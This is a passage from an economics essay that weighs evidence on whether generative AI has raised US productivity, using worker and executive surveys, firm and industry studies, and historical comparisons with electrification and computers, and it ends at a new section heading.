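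The post also estimates that workers are 33% more productive in each hour that they use AI, and notes that this matches the average result of several randomized experiments. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the economists could only estimate that AI assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of all work hours. Dividing the 1.1% productivity gain by the midpoint of that range gives 33%, but using the low and high ends gives 85% and 20%.

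The calculation assumes that workers turn saved time into output. A claims handler who finishes early and doesn't tell anyone may work more slowly for the rest of the afternoon, which the post calls "on-the-job leisure". That makes the handler better off, but the insurer settles no more claims. The post cites an estimate that only 5.4% of firms had formally adopted generative AI by February 2024, so many employers would not have known there was spare time to use. The 1.1% is therefore best read as the gain that was possible by late 2024, compared with having no generative AI. It also relies on people's guesses about how their week would have gone without AI, and someone who remembers how fast AI wrote a draft may forget the time spent correcting it.

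### More users, with similar savings

By the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults were using generative AI for work in a given week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?*, an August 2026 post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog. The share of work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. The share of hours saved reached 2.17%, up from 1.41% in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

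If hours saved still convert into output at the 2024 rate, the possible gain grew from 1.1% to about 1.7% by mid-2026. That is an extra 0.4 percentage points a year, small enough to go unnoticed in the national figures.

Most of the increase in time saved came from new users. Dividing hours saved by the share of workers using AI gives about 5.5% per user in 2026, close to the 5.4% of November 2024. Each hour of work with AI also saved roughly a third of an hour, about as much as before, even though AI models had improved greatly. New users may be less skilled with AI than early users, which would lower the average. The survey also records very large savings poorly because its top answer is "more than 4" hours, so a programmer who hands two days of work to an AI agent counts the same as one who saves five hours.

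In September 2026, the St. Louis Fed published two new measures of AI use at work, the share of workers in each occupation who use AI and the share of those doing each job task who use AI for it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), as reprinted by Equitable Growth, reports that in more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI. At least half use it in only 40% of occupations, and for fewer than 3% of tasks. In the working paper behind the post, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call this adoption "widespread but shallow" and note that people doing very similar work differ a great deal in whether they use AI. Such uneven use makes it hard to reorganize work around AI. An insurer, for example, would struggle to redesign its claims process around an assistant that only four in ten of its claims handlers use.

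### What executives tell central banks

Executives see much less of a gain so far than workers do. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of their firms used some form of AI. Yet 89% of the executives said that AI had not affected labor productivity at their firm over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. (In the paper's February version, Yotzov and colleagues had put both shares at "over 80%", before revising them in March.)

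The survey defined productivity as the volume of sales per employee and offered five answers, from a large negative effect to a large positive one. To calculate an average, the researchers counted a small effect, meaning less than 5%, as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The average gain over the past three years was 0.29%. For the next three years, 25% of executives expected a small gain and 12% a large one:

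0.25 × 2.5% + 0.12 × 7.5% ≈ 1.5%

Executives expected an average productivity gain of 1.4%, a published figure lowered by the few who expected a loss. US executives expected more, about 2.3%. Of all executives, 60% expected no effect. The method limits how much a few firms expecting large gains can raise the average, because it counts a firm that expects to become 40% more productive as gaining only 7.5%.

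Yotzov and colleagues trust the forecasts partly because executives on these panels have predicted their own sales and staffing well in the past. In one set of results, firms that expected sales to grow 10 percentage points faster than other firms' sales grew about 5 points faster on average. The forecasts were informative, but they overstated the differences between firms. They also looked only one year ahead and were not about AI. The AI forecasts look three years ahead and can't be checked until around the end of 2028.

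Answers also depend on how researchers phrase the question. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 US finance chiefs and other financial executives how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025. The average answer was 1.8%. They also asked how AI had changed revenue and the number of employees, and calculated a second figure from those answers:

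implied productivity gain = AI's effect on revenue − AI's effect on employment

Suppose an insurer's finance chief says that AI raised output per worker by 3%, but also that it raised revenue by 1% and left staff numbers unchanged. The revenue and staffing figures imply a gain of only 1%. Across the sample, the gain implied this way was 0.6%, a third of what executives reported directly. For 2026, executives expected a gain of 3.0% when asked directly, while their revenue and staffing expectations implied 1.8%.

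Baslandze and colleagues think the likely reason is that some of the benefit reaches revenue a year later. They note that the gain executives reported for 2025 is about the same as the implied gain for 2026. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives in the same survey, so the match shows only that they expect the revenue to come. Some of the improvement might never turn into revenue, for example if competition forces firms to lower their prices. The median reported gain for 2025 was zero even on the question that produced higher estimates, which fits the result from the four-country survey.

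### Why the same people sound more hopeful on earnings calls

About 95% of AI-related productivity sentences on earnings calls described an increase, but only 37% of executives in the four-country survey expected one. Much of this difference comes from who gets counted. The survey includes the majority who expect no gain, whereas an executive who says nothing about AI and productivity adds no sentence to the St. Louis study. The survey also covers many small and unlisted firms, and in Britain the executives of larger firms expected bigger gains. The labels in the St. Louis study also do not show how large a gain an executive expects.

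The audience probably affects what executives say, too. Those in the four-country survey are unpaid for answering the questionnaire, and most have no investors listening and no share price to support. In Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026), Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, gave a similar account of her own conversations, saying that companies "say they haven't seen the productivity yet".

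Executives in the survey had no reason to impress anyone, but they still expected a gain about five times as large as the one they had seen. This shows that executives' focus on the future during earnings calls isn't just a performance for investors. The focus was weaker in the survey, though. If each past effect that firms reported and each future gain they expected counted as one sentence, about 77% of the sentences would be about the future, compared with about 95% on the calls. Speaking to investors may well strengthen a focus that would exist anyway.

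### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

Researchers can also avoid opinions and compare the accounts of firms that use AI with those of firms that do not, but the two groups already differed before AI arrived. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) linked OpenAI's customer records to the accounts of US public companies. Companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, were bigger and more valuable than others, and they spent more heavily on research and administration. If these companies turn out to be more productive, the reason may be these differences rather than ChatGPT.

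The paper, which OpenAI staff wrote with two academics the company paid, measures use, not productivity. The amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organizations that had bought it by June 2025. But the amount of text is a poor guide to time saved. Over roughly the same months, the share of US work hours that people said AI had saved them rose by only about a fifth.

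Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to separate AI's effect from existing differences between firms. They used data on more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the United States. They matched each European firm with similar US firms and used the share of those US firms that had adopted AI to predict whether the European firm would adopt it. A Dutch machine maker's success can't change how many American machine makers use AI, so the prediction shouldn't be distorted by successful firms adopting AI more often. They found that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4% without reducing employment in the short run.

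The method fails if the US adoption rate is related to European productivity in some other way. For example, cloud software or strong demand might have been raising productivity in both the US and Europe in the same industries where American firms adopt AI early. The study would then attribute to AI gains that came from something else. The researchers matched firms on several characteristics to reduce this risk, but no test can rule it out.

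The 4% is a one-time rise in the level of productivity at firms that adopt AI, not annual growth. If those firms employed a third of all workers, productivity across the economy would rise by roughly 1.3%. The gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms, and firms that spent on software, data and training gained more from AI. Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* reports that 45% of large firms and 24% of small firms in the same study had adopted AI.

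A 4% gain is hard to reconcile with the executives' average of 0.29%, even after allowing for firms that don't use AI. An executive might not notice a gain of that size among changes in prices, demand and staffing. The two studies may also define "using AI" differently. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 studies of firms and found that researchers often leave the definition unclear. For example, 7% of US firms say they use AI when asked about producing goods or services, but 17% do when asked about any business function. Castellacci describes the estimated productivity effects as positive on average but still limited.

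The studies also disagree about the source of the gains. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gains they measured to capital deepening. Baslandze and colleagues found that capital deepening accounted for only about 15% of the implied gain at the firms they studied, partly because most firms pay for AI by subscription, which doesn't count as capital. If that holds generally, more of AI's benefit at ordinary firms should eventually appear in total factor productivity.

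### Industries

Industry data offer another test because firms in some industries use far more AI than those in others. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed study, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) compared the period from the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025 with the 2010s. They calculated how much each industry contributed to national growth in output per hour, which depends on the industry's productivity growth and its share of the economy. National output per hour grew about 2.5% a year in the recent period, more than double the 1.2% of the 2010s, but they concluded that the pickup was "not yet broad-based".

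They ranked industries from the lowest contribution to growth to the highest and added up the contributions one by one. The running total stayed at or below zero until they had included industries making up about 64% of the economy. Losses in some of those industries cancelled out gains in others, so the remaining 36% supplied all the net growth.

Productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. AI use accounted for about 19% of the variation in growth between industries, but less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to productivity growth had risen since the 2010s. Manufacturing, for instance, used less AI than the information sector, yet its contribution rose more. Çakır Melek and Miller warn that faster-growing industries might adopt more AI because they are doing well.

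In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) looked for the same link using workers' reported time savings. According to Vistage, a coaching company for business leaders, they found that productivity grew 2.7 percentage points faster in industries where workers saved an additional 1% of their hours. Saving 1% of hours can raise output per hour by only about 1%, so something else must also have helped the industries that use AI most.

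Three regional Federal Reserve banks have published results for the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers, and they seem to conflict.

| Source | What it compares | Recent period | Earlier period | Result for the information sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Çakır Melek and Miller (Kansas City) | Contribution to national productivity growth | Mid-2022 to mid-2025 | 2010–2019 | Among the top four industries, whose contributions nearly doubled on average |
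| Li (San Francisco) | Contribution to national productivity growth | 2024–2025 | 2006–2019 | No faster growth in its contribution |
| St. Louis Fed | Growth in output per worker | Year to mid-2026 | Average for 2010–2026 | 13.7%, against an average of 7.7% |

Li found that, among the industries with the highest AI use, only professional services had clearly raised its contribution, while finance, education and information had not. But the information sector's productivity was already growing quickly long before ChatGPT, so it could keep growing very fast and still show no increase on Li's measure. The year of 13.7% growth also began in the quarter where the Kansas City data end, and half of it falls after the years Li examined. All three results would be right if the sector sped up in late 2025 or 2026, although a single year could also be a temporary jump.

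The information sector employs only 1.8% of US workers but produces a larger share of output. If it makes up 5% of the economy, growing 6 points faster than usual would add 0.3 points to national productivity growth in that year. Some of this may come from building data centers rather than from people working better with AI. Data centers have a lot of equipment and few employees, so building more of them raises the sector's output per worker through capital deepening. Like Amazon's and Alphabet's spending, that would reflect the sale of AI more than its use.

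### From saved hours to the national total

The surveys of workers make it possible to write out what a national gain depends on:

national gain ≈ share of workers using AI × share of their hours spent with AI × time saved per hour with AI × share of saved time that becomes output

For mid-2026, the first three numbers are about 39%, 16% and 34%, which multiply to about 2.1% of all work hours. Nobody has measured the last number, the share of saved time that becomes output. If it were half, the gain would be about 1%. The formula leaves out the adjustment for equipment and pay in the economists' model, but including it would not change the estimate much.

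The executives' answers imply a much lower conversion rate. When the executives took the survey, US workers were reporting savings of about 2% of hours, while US executives put the gain in sales per employee at less than 0.3%, about a seventh as much. Either most of the saved time was not turning into sales, workers were overestimating the time they saved, or executives had not noticed the gain.

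Forecasts differ largely because economists use different numbers in calculations of this kind. Yotzov and colleagues contrast two forecasts. Daron Acemoglu's estimate multiplies the cost that AI saves in each task by that task's share of the economy. For example, if AI cut costs by 30% in tasks that made up 2% of all costs, the whole economy would gain 0.6%. Using his own figures, Acemoglu estimates that TFP will rise by at most 0.66% over ten years. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add 1.5 points a year to labor productivity growth over a decade. If all the time that workers said they saved had become output, the gain of 1.1% by late 2024 would already have exceeded Acemoglu's ten-year limit. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how workers use the time they save.

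Suppose an insurer has 20 claims handlers and AI saves each of them 5% of the week. Together they save one full-time handler's hours. If the insurer sells more policies, the same 20 people can handle the extra claims, and labor productivity rises at once. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, companies in the bank's district mostly describe this kind of growth with existing staff. If the number of claims stays the same, productivity rises only when the insurer pays for fewer hours. Among British executives who expected AI to reduce their workforce, about two-thirds of the reduction was to come from hiring fewer people. An insurer that does this won't see productivity rise until a handler leaves and isn't replaced.

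## Whether the delay fits the history of electricity and computers

Economists have previously seen a gap between adopting a technology and becoming more productive. In Lichtenberg's article, Ozkan and Kalyani compared AI with two earlier cases, electricity and computers. Kalyani said that technologies usually take 20 to 30 years to spread, so a lag of only three to five years for AI "would be a huge change".

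A lag of three to five years from ChatGPT's release would end between late 2025 and late 2027. If the longer timetable is right, executives who put 95% of AI's gains in the future are describing an ordinary early stage, and weak national figures in 2026 are no reason for disappointment. The argument depends mostly on the history of electricity and computers.

### How factories switched to electricity

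The economic historian Paul David made the comparison well known with his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which tried to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts David's observation that about as much time had passed between Edison's lamp and 1900 as between the memory chip and 1990.

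*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what happened inside the factories. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room.

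Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Most early adopters replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. Engineers then tried dividing the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. This typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so total costs fell by less than 1% even in the best case.

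The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. It usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive, because the motors often needed five to seven times as much total capacity. But owners could now arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. With no shafts overhead, they could install cranes and better lighting, and they could extend a building without stopping production. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers who had electrified. Many said output had risen 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

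Crocker's figures resemble the median gain of around 30% that companies now report to investors for particular uses of AI. Both sets of figures come from firms with good news to share. The manufacturers may well have been right about their own factories, but productivity across American manufacturing did not start growing quickly for almost two more decades.

Devine gives several reasons for the delay. Few owners would scrap shafts and engines that still worked, so the new layout was easier to introduce in new factories. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines around motors. Small manufacturers often could not afford their own generators and had to wait for power companies to reach them. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. A shoe factory in Maine still used electricity to turn its old line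 shafts in 1962.

### The surge of the 1920s

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year over the next ten years. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. The paper compares this widespread speedup to yeast, which makes a whole loaf rise, as opposed to mushrooms, which spring up here and there.

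The pickup in US productivity since 2022 seems to be less widespread across industries than the growth of the 1920s. In the Kansas City Fed's study, industries making up about 36% of the economy supplied all the net growth. This difference doesn't count against the analogy with electricity, because the 1920s figures describe a period when electricity was already raising productivity, and AI may still be at an earlier stage.

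Part of the reason that payoffs come late is arithmetic. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, notes that a cost-saving technology adds most to TFP growth only after it has spread more than halfway. A simple version of the argument uses *D* for the share of production that uses the new method and *s* for the fraction of cost that the method saves:

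TFP growth from the technology = *s* × yearly rise in *D* / (1 − *s* × *D*)

New technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so *D* rises fastest at the halfway point. Productivity growth peaks slightly later because the denominator, average cost compared with the old method, keeps shrinking, which makes each further saving a larger percentage of the remaining cost. If the new method saves 30%, the peak comes when *D* is about 54%. Electric motors had reached 53% when the surge began.

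The formula fits the history closely, but it cannot explain the surge by itself. Electric motors' share of factory power rose 48 percentage points between 1899 and 1919 and only 25 points in the 1920s. If every motor had saved the same fraction of cost, much of the benefit would have arrived before 1919, so the saving per motor must have grown. A motor saved very little when it turned the old shafts but a great deal when it let the owner rebuild the factory. David found that the surge was strongly associated with motors that drove individual machines. For AI, this means that the number of users is a poor guide to when the benefits will arrive, because most users may be using it the way the Taftville mill used its motor.

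David and Wright attribute the surge to a change in the labor market as well as to electrification. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labor more efficiently. Britain offers a partial check, because its factories electrified too. Manufacturing TFP growth there rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% in 1924–37, still far below the American rate. David and Wright suggest that American firms benefited from their management experience and from a growing supply of high school graduates.

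In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) are more skeptical. They made new estimates for 38 sectors from 1899 to 1941, with a better measure of workers' education, and rejected the claim that spillovers from electricity and other great inventions drove TFP growth. Even industries such as construction, farming and food sometimes contributed a lot. They attribute most of the growth to an American economy that readily let new firms and methods replace old ones. Their estimates cover the whole private economy over four decades, so electricity could still have been decisive in the factories of the 1920s. But if much of the growth had other causes, it is less certain when electricity raised productivity and how long the lag was.

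### Computers and Solow's remark

Productivity growth had been weak for years when Robert Solow made his remark about computers in 1987, and it stayed weak. By the official figures David used, labor productivity grew 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, compared with about 3.1% from 1950 to 1972. TFP grew only 0.11% a year from 1988 to 1996. That is almost as low as the 0.07% in the St. Louis Fed post, but it lasted eight years, so it is much less likely to be noise.

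Computers were also less common than Solow's joke implied. They provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. David compares the late 1980s with the start of the twentieth century, when factories had only begun to electrify.

David also blames the way companies used personal computers. In the 1970s, offices began to buy word-processing machines built for repetitive documents such as contracts and insurance forms. General-purpose computers replaced them in the 1980s. Employees could do many more things with these, but someone had to maintain the machines, store the files and learn each new version of the software. Owning a personal computer could cost a company ten times what it had paid for the machine. Letters and presentations looked better, but few companies reorganized the work of whole departments.

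AI assistants are general-purpose tools too, and people largely decide for themselves how to use them. Bick, Blandin and colleagues describe AI adoption as "widespread but shallow", which would also have fit office computers in 1987.

Productivity growth finally picked up in the mid-1990s, but officials could not see it at the time. In the speech *The AI Moment?* (2026), Daly, who joined the San Francisco Fed during those years, cites the data for 1995 and 1996 as a warning. They did not signal faster growth, and only later revisions showed that it had begun before 1995. Alan Greenspan, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, distrusted the official numbers because companies were investing so heavily in technology, so he looked at individual businesses instead. Retailers were using computers to hold less stock, and trucking companies were using GPS to avoid driving empty trucks.

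Daly and others at the San Francisco Fed also visited firms in the 1990s and found many asking how to completely change the way they produced things. In Daly's present-day example, however, lenders use AI to review loan documents and check applications, which saves time and money but leaves the rest of the process unchanged. Daly compares this to putting an electric motor in an unchanged factory, and acknowledges that generative AI may not be the innovation that reorganizes the economy.

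### Mixed signals in 1997 and now

The 1990s have become the main source of optimism about the weak figures of 2026. Both measures in the model that Abdelrahman and Foerster of the San Francisco Fed use now clearly signal a boom in that decade, while for the end of 2025 they are 57% and 21%. But the model uses the whole record to estimate each quarter, so its result for 1995 already reflects the fast growth that followed.

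Abdelrahman and Foerster therefore ran the model again using only data through 1997. The results were much less clear. Both probabilities were rising in 1996 and 1997, and labor productivity gave the more optimistic signal, as it does today. Even this test overstates what economists could have known in 1997, because it uses revised data that they did not have.

The rerun shows that mixed signals do not rule out a boom. Whether they make one more likely depends on how often the same pattern appears when no boom follows:

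odds of a boom after seeing the pattern = odds before × (how often the pattern appears with a boom / how often it appears without one)

Suppose the odds of a boom start at one to three, or 25%, as Musalem's staff estimated for early 2026. If the pattern is twice as common with a boom as without one, the odds rise to two to three, or 40%. If it is equally common in both cases, the probability stays at 25%.

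Abdelrahman and Foerster tested only an episode that ended well, so their rerun can't show how much more likely the same pattern is before a good outcome than before a bad one. The difference is probably small, because any surge in investment gives workers more equipment, which tends to raise labor productivity faster than TFP whether or not the equipment ever leads to better ways of working. The resemblance to 1997 is encouraging but weak evidence.

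### How slowly new technologies spread

Kalyani's claim about slow diffusion has support from research on far more technologies than electricity and computers. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2024), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues searched patents for phrases that did not exist before 1970 and used Wikipedia to pick out those that referred to technologies. This gave them 1,286 technologies, including cloud computing, smartphones and machine learning. They then found 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one of them.

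To measure how evenly jobs had spread, they compared 917 urban areas across the United States:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the technology's job share across areas / average job share

The measure of concentration is zero if the technology makes up the same share of job advertisements everywhere, and high if a few places such as San Jose have most of the jobs. On average it fell 18.5% in the first decade after a technology emerged. At that pace it would reach zero in about 54 years, which agrees with the study's estimate that jobs take more than 50 years to disperse fully. The figure is an extrapolation, since the advertisements cover only ten years.

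Even if jobs take fifty years to disperse, productivity may rise sooner. An insurer in Ohio, for example, can use cloud software made in San Jose without mentioning it in a job advertisement. Kalyani and colleagues found that jobs developing and producing a technology stay near the place that pioneered it, while less skilled jobs using it spread much faster. Using a technology matters more for national productivity than developing or producing it. They also warn that employers stop mentioning a technology once everyone takes it for granted, just as employers no longer ask for experience with electricity.

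A technology can raise productivity before it has reached every area equally. Factory productivity began to surge when electric motors supplied only about half of the power. A technology could also spread to every town without making anyone much more productive. The study is good evidence that new technologies spread slowly across the country, which gives some support to Kalyani's figure of 20 to 30 years. But it did not measure productivity, so it cannot show when AI will raise it.

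### What the two cases can show

The length of a lag also depends on when the count begins. Daly starts with the scientists who established the principles of electric power and concludes that electricity took nearly a century to transform the economy. Counting from Edison gives a lag of about 40 years.

| Technology | Start of the count | Productivity surge | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Scientific principles, 1830s | 1920s | About 90 years |
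| Electricity | Edison's commercial lighting, 1879 | From 1919 | 40 years |
| Electricity | Motors near 5% of factory power, 1899 | From 1919 | 20 years |
| Computers | Microprocessor, about 1971 | Mid-1990s | About 25 years |
| AI | Early research, 1940s and 1950s | None clearly due to AI | 70 years or more so far |
| AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | None clearly due to AI | 4 years so far |

The claim that a lag of three to five years would break with precedent depends partly on when AI began. Neither ChatGPT nor the 1950s is a wrong starting point, but a payoff in 2027 would be very fast counting from the first and rather slow counting from the second.

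A more serious problem is that economists study electricity and computers because both eventually raised productivity. They can show how long successful technologies took, but not how likely a promising technology is to succeed. The label "general-purpose technology" doesn't solve this problem, because people often apply it in hindsight. David and Wright mention a list of such technologies that runs from the waterwheel to the laser, and worry that history may not have been long enough for so many revolutions.

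David recalls that nuclear power came with promises of electricity too cheap to meter. In 1965, someone could plausibly have explained its small effect on the economy by pointing out that factories had needed 40 years to adapt to electric motors, but the promised abundance never came.

Weak productivity figures four years after ChatGPT are what one would expect if AI raises productivity late, but also if it never raises it much. They are evidence only against a large and quick gain. In 1999 David, who did more than anyone to popularize the analogy, wrote with Wright that history could show it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge had to come. Ozkan and Kalyani have good grounds for saying it is too early to be disappointed in AI, but Kalyani's prediction that "the aggregate gains will be in the future" needs other evidence.

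### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

People have taken up AI much faster than factories took up electric motors. Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, about four in ten employed adults were using generative AI for work in a given week. Motors took about 26 years from their first use in a factory to supply 25% of factory power. An insurer can use AI without putting up a new building because its staff already have computers and an internet connection.

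The comparison looks different when based on how much people use AI. The share of work hours in which people used it grew about 28% a year between 2024 and mid-2026, to 6.3%. By David's figures, the share of factory power from motors that drove individual machines or tools grew 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and computers' share of equipment services grew 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. AI got through the earliest stage very quickly, but its use has since grown at about the same rate as the use of those motors and computers did.

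If AI's share of work hours continued along an S-curve through the 2024 and 2026 survey readings, it would reach half in about 2036, some 14 years after ChatGPT's release. This projection is only illustrative, because two readings are a weak basis for a forecast, AI may never assist half of all work, and David warned that such numerical matches are usually coincidences. The survey also counts people's hours, so it largely misses work that AI agents do unsupervised.

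The fall in the cost of AI has no precedent in the history of electricity or computers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary widely with the test and the level of performance, and those cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. Electricity's real price fell 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, the fastest decline in David's figures. At that rate, a 13-fold fall would have taken about 24 years.

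The economist Jack Triplett used the same kind of argument in 1998 to dismiss the comparison between computers and electricity, because the price of computing was falling much faster than the price of electricity had. David disputed the numbers but also replied that price did not set the pace, because companies had to change too many other things at the same time. His reply also applies to AI. Large US companies spend less than 0.5% of revenue on running AI models, by Goldman Sachs' estimate, so even free AI would save them almost nothing directly. The coal savings from early electric motors were small for the same reason.

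Lower prices can still bring in new users. David and Wright found that electrification gained real momentum only after 1914, when power companies' rates fell substantially. Cheap AI could similarly reach small firms, or make it affordable for an insurer to have an AI agent read every old claim file. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the best models anywhere. If that still holds, a good home computer can now run a model as capable as the best one executives could have used at the time of the last calls in the St. Louis data.

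Executives' 2025 forecasts may have been too cautious about what AI would be able to do, because the best models have improved greatly since then. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that leading models scored under 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, which is made up of unfamiliar environments that people can solve. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

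AI might also help companies adopt it, which neither electric motors nor early computers could do. For example, an AI agent can write the software that connects an insurer's claims system to its payments system, or suggest a different order of tasks. The bank BMO cites a 2025 Federal Reserve study that raised the possibility that generative AI could also speed up research and invention. If so, companies might find profitable uses for AI sooner than they did for electricity.

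### What firms still have to change

Better and cheaper models shorten the wait only if they remove what is holding companies back. Suppose the insurer's staff spend ten hours on a typical claim, including two hours drafting letters and reports. If AI cuts the drafting time by 90%, the claim takes 8.2 hours. A model that halves the remaining drafting time brings this down to 8.1. Even instant drafting would leave eight hours of phone calls, inspections and approvals, so labor productivity could rise by at most 25%. Ozkan makes a similar point in Lichtenberg's article, saying that two people still have to schedule a meeting and show up, however fast AI has made everything around it.

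The worker surveys fit this explanation. Time savings per hour of AI use have been flat, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models raise productivity automatically, even allowing for less skilled new users.

To get past the limit, the insurer would have to change the other eight hours. It might let AI settle simple claims without a handler, drop an approval step that existed only to catch drafting mistakes, and retrain staff for disputed cases. Each change requires the company to make decisions about liability, jobs and authority, however good the model is. One reason to expect AI to raise productivity sooner than electricity did is that physical equipment is not the main obstacle here. But personal computers still took decades to show up in the productivity figures, even though they needed replacing within a few years, unlike factory buildings.

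Executives may also underestimate how long such changes take. David used the phrase "technological presbyopia", after age-related farsightedness, to describe people who see a technology's distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. He applied it to the electrical engineers of the early twentieth century, but it would also fit an executive who correctly predicts that AI will transform claims handling but expects it to happen by next year, which is too soon. Axios observed in May 2026 that business leaders take an AI productivity surge more for granted than their predecessors did in the 1990s. That confidence helps fund data centers, but insurers still have to redesign their claims departments.

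New companies may do much of the reorganizing. Devine found that power companies had trouble selling to manufacturers that already generated their own electricity, and did better with those building new factories. Similarly, an insurer founded in 2026 can plan its claims process around AI without having to remove old approval steps. National productivity would then rise as such firms took customers from older ones or pressured them to change. That could happen within a few years in software, where customers switch easily, and much more slowly in hospitals or insurance, where regulation and long contracts protect existing firms. If AI does pay off, the lag seems most likely to be longer than Kalyani's three to five years but well short of electricity's 40. The evidence doesn't narrow the range much further.

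## Whether real gains could be missing from the statistics

A long lag is one explanation for weak productivity figures. Ozkan suggested another in the *Fortune* interview, that AI has already made companies more productive in ways the figures leave out. He said some things will become more abundant and so "probably less valuable". Lichtenberg went further, writing that the gains and the falling prices cancel out, so real gains don't show up in the statistics. The article's examples were marketing materials, animations and passable news stories, which anyone can now produce.

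Ozkan's remark is standard economics, since prices usually fall when supply grows. But Lichtenberg's addition doesn't follow from it, because statisticians adjust for price changes before they calculate productivity.

### When a falling price hides a gain

Take a studio whose illustrators work 100 hours and produce 100 illustrations, which sell for $10 each. With AI they produce 200 in the same time, but competing studios have AI too, and the price drops to $5. The studio earns $1,000 both times. To find real output, statisticians divide this revenue by a price deflator:

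real output = revenue / price deflator

| | Before AI | With AI, deflator records the price fall | With AI, deflator misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Revenue | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Price deflator | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Real output | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Real output per hour | $10 | $20 | $10 |

If the deflator drops to 0.50, measured real output per hour doubles, as it should. If the deflator stays at 1.00, productivity appears unchanged. If it records only half of the price fall, dropping to 0.75, productivity appears to rise by a third. A falling price therefore hides a gain only to the extent that the deflator misses the fall. The cancellation Lichtenberg describes does happen in company studies that use revenue per employee, like those by Soto and by Yu and colleagues, because these studies have no price index for each firm.

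A faulty deflator may leave the national total unchanged, because GDP includes only business investment and final sales, such as sales to consumers, governments and foreign buyers. Suppose a publisher buys all of the studio's illustrations and sells $5,000 worth of magazines at unchanged prices. If the deflator for illustrations is right, the studio's real output is $2,000 and the publisher adds the other $3,000. If it is wrong, statisticians credit the studio with $1,000 and the publisher with $4,000. The total is $5,000 either way, so the mistake only moves output from one industry to another.

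Official statistics have missed real gains in computer chips. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) points out that official data greatly understated how fast microprocessor prices were falling. But manufacturers build microprocessors into other products, so the error could affect GDP only through foreign trade. US imports and exports of chips roughly balanced, so the error had little effect on GDP.

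Much of what companies spend on AI goes into making other products. The gain can still be missed when statisticians measure those products. If a magazine now has twice as many illustrations for the same price, readers are getting more for their money, and statisticians would have to account for that when they measure magazine prices.

### Putting a price on AI

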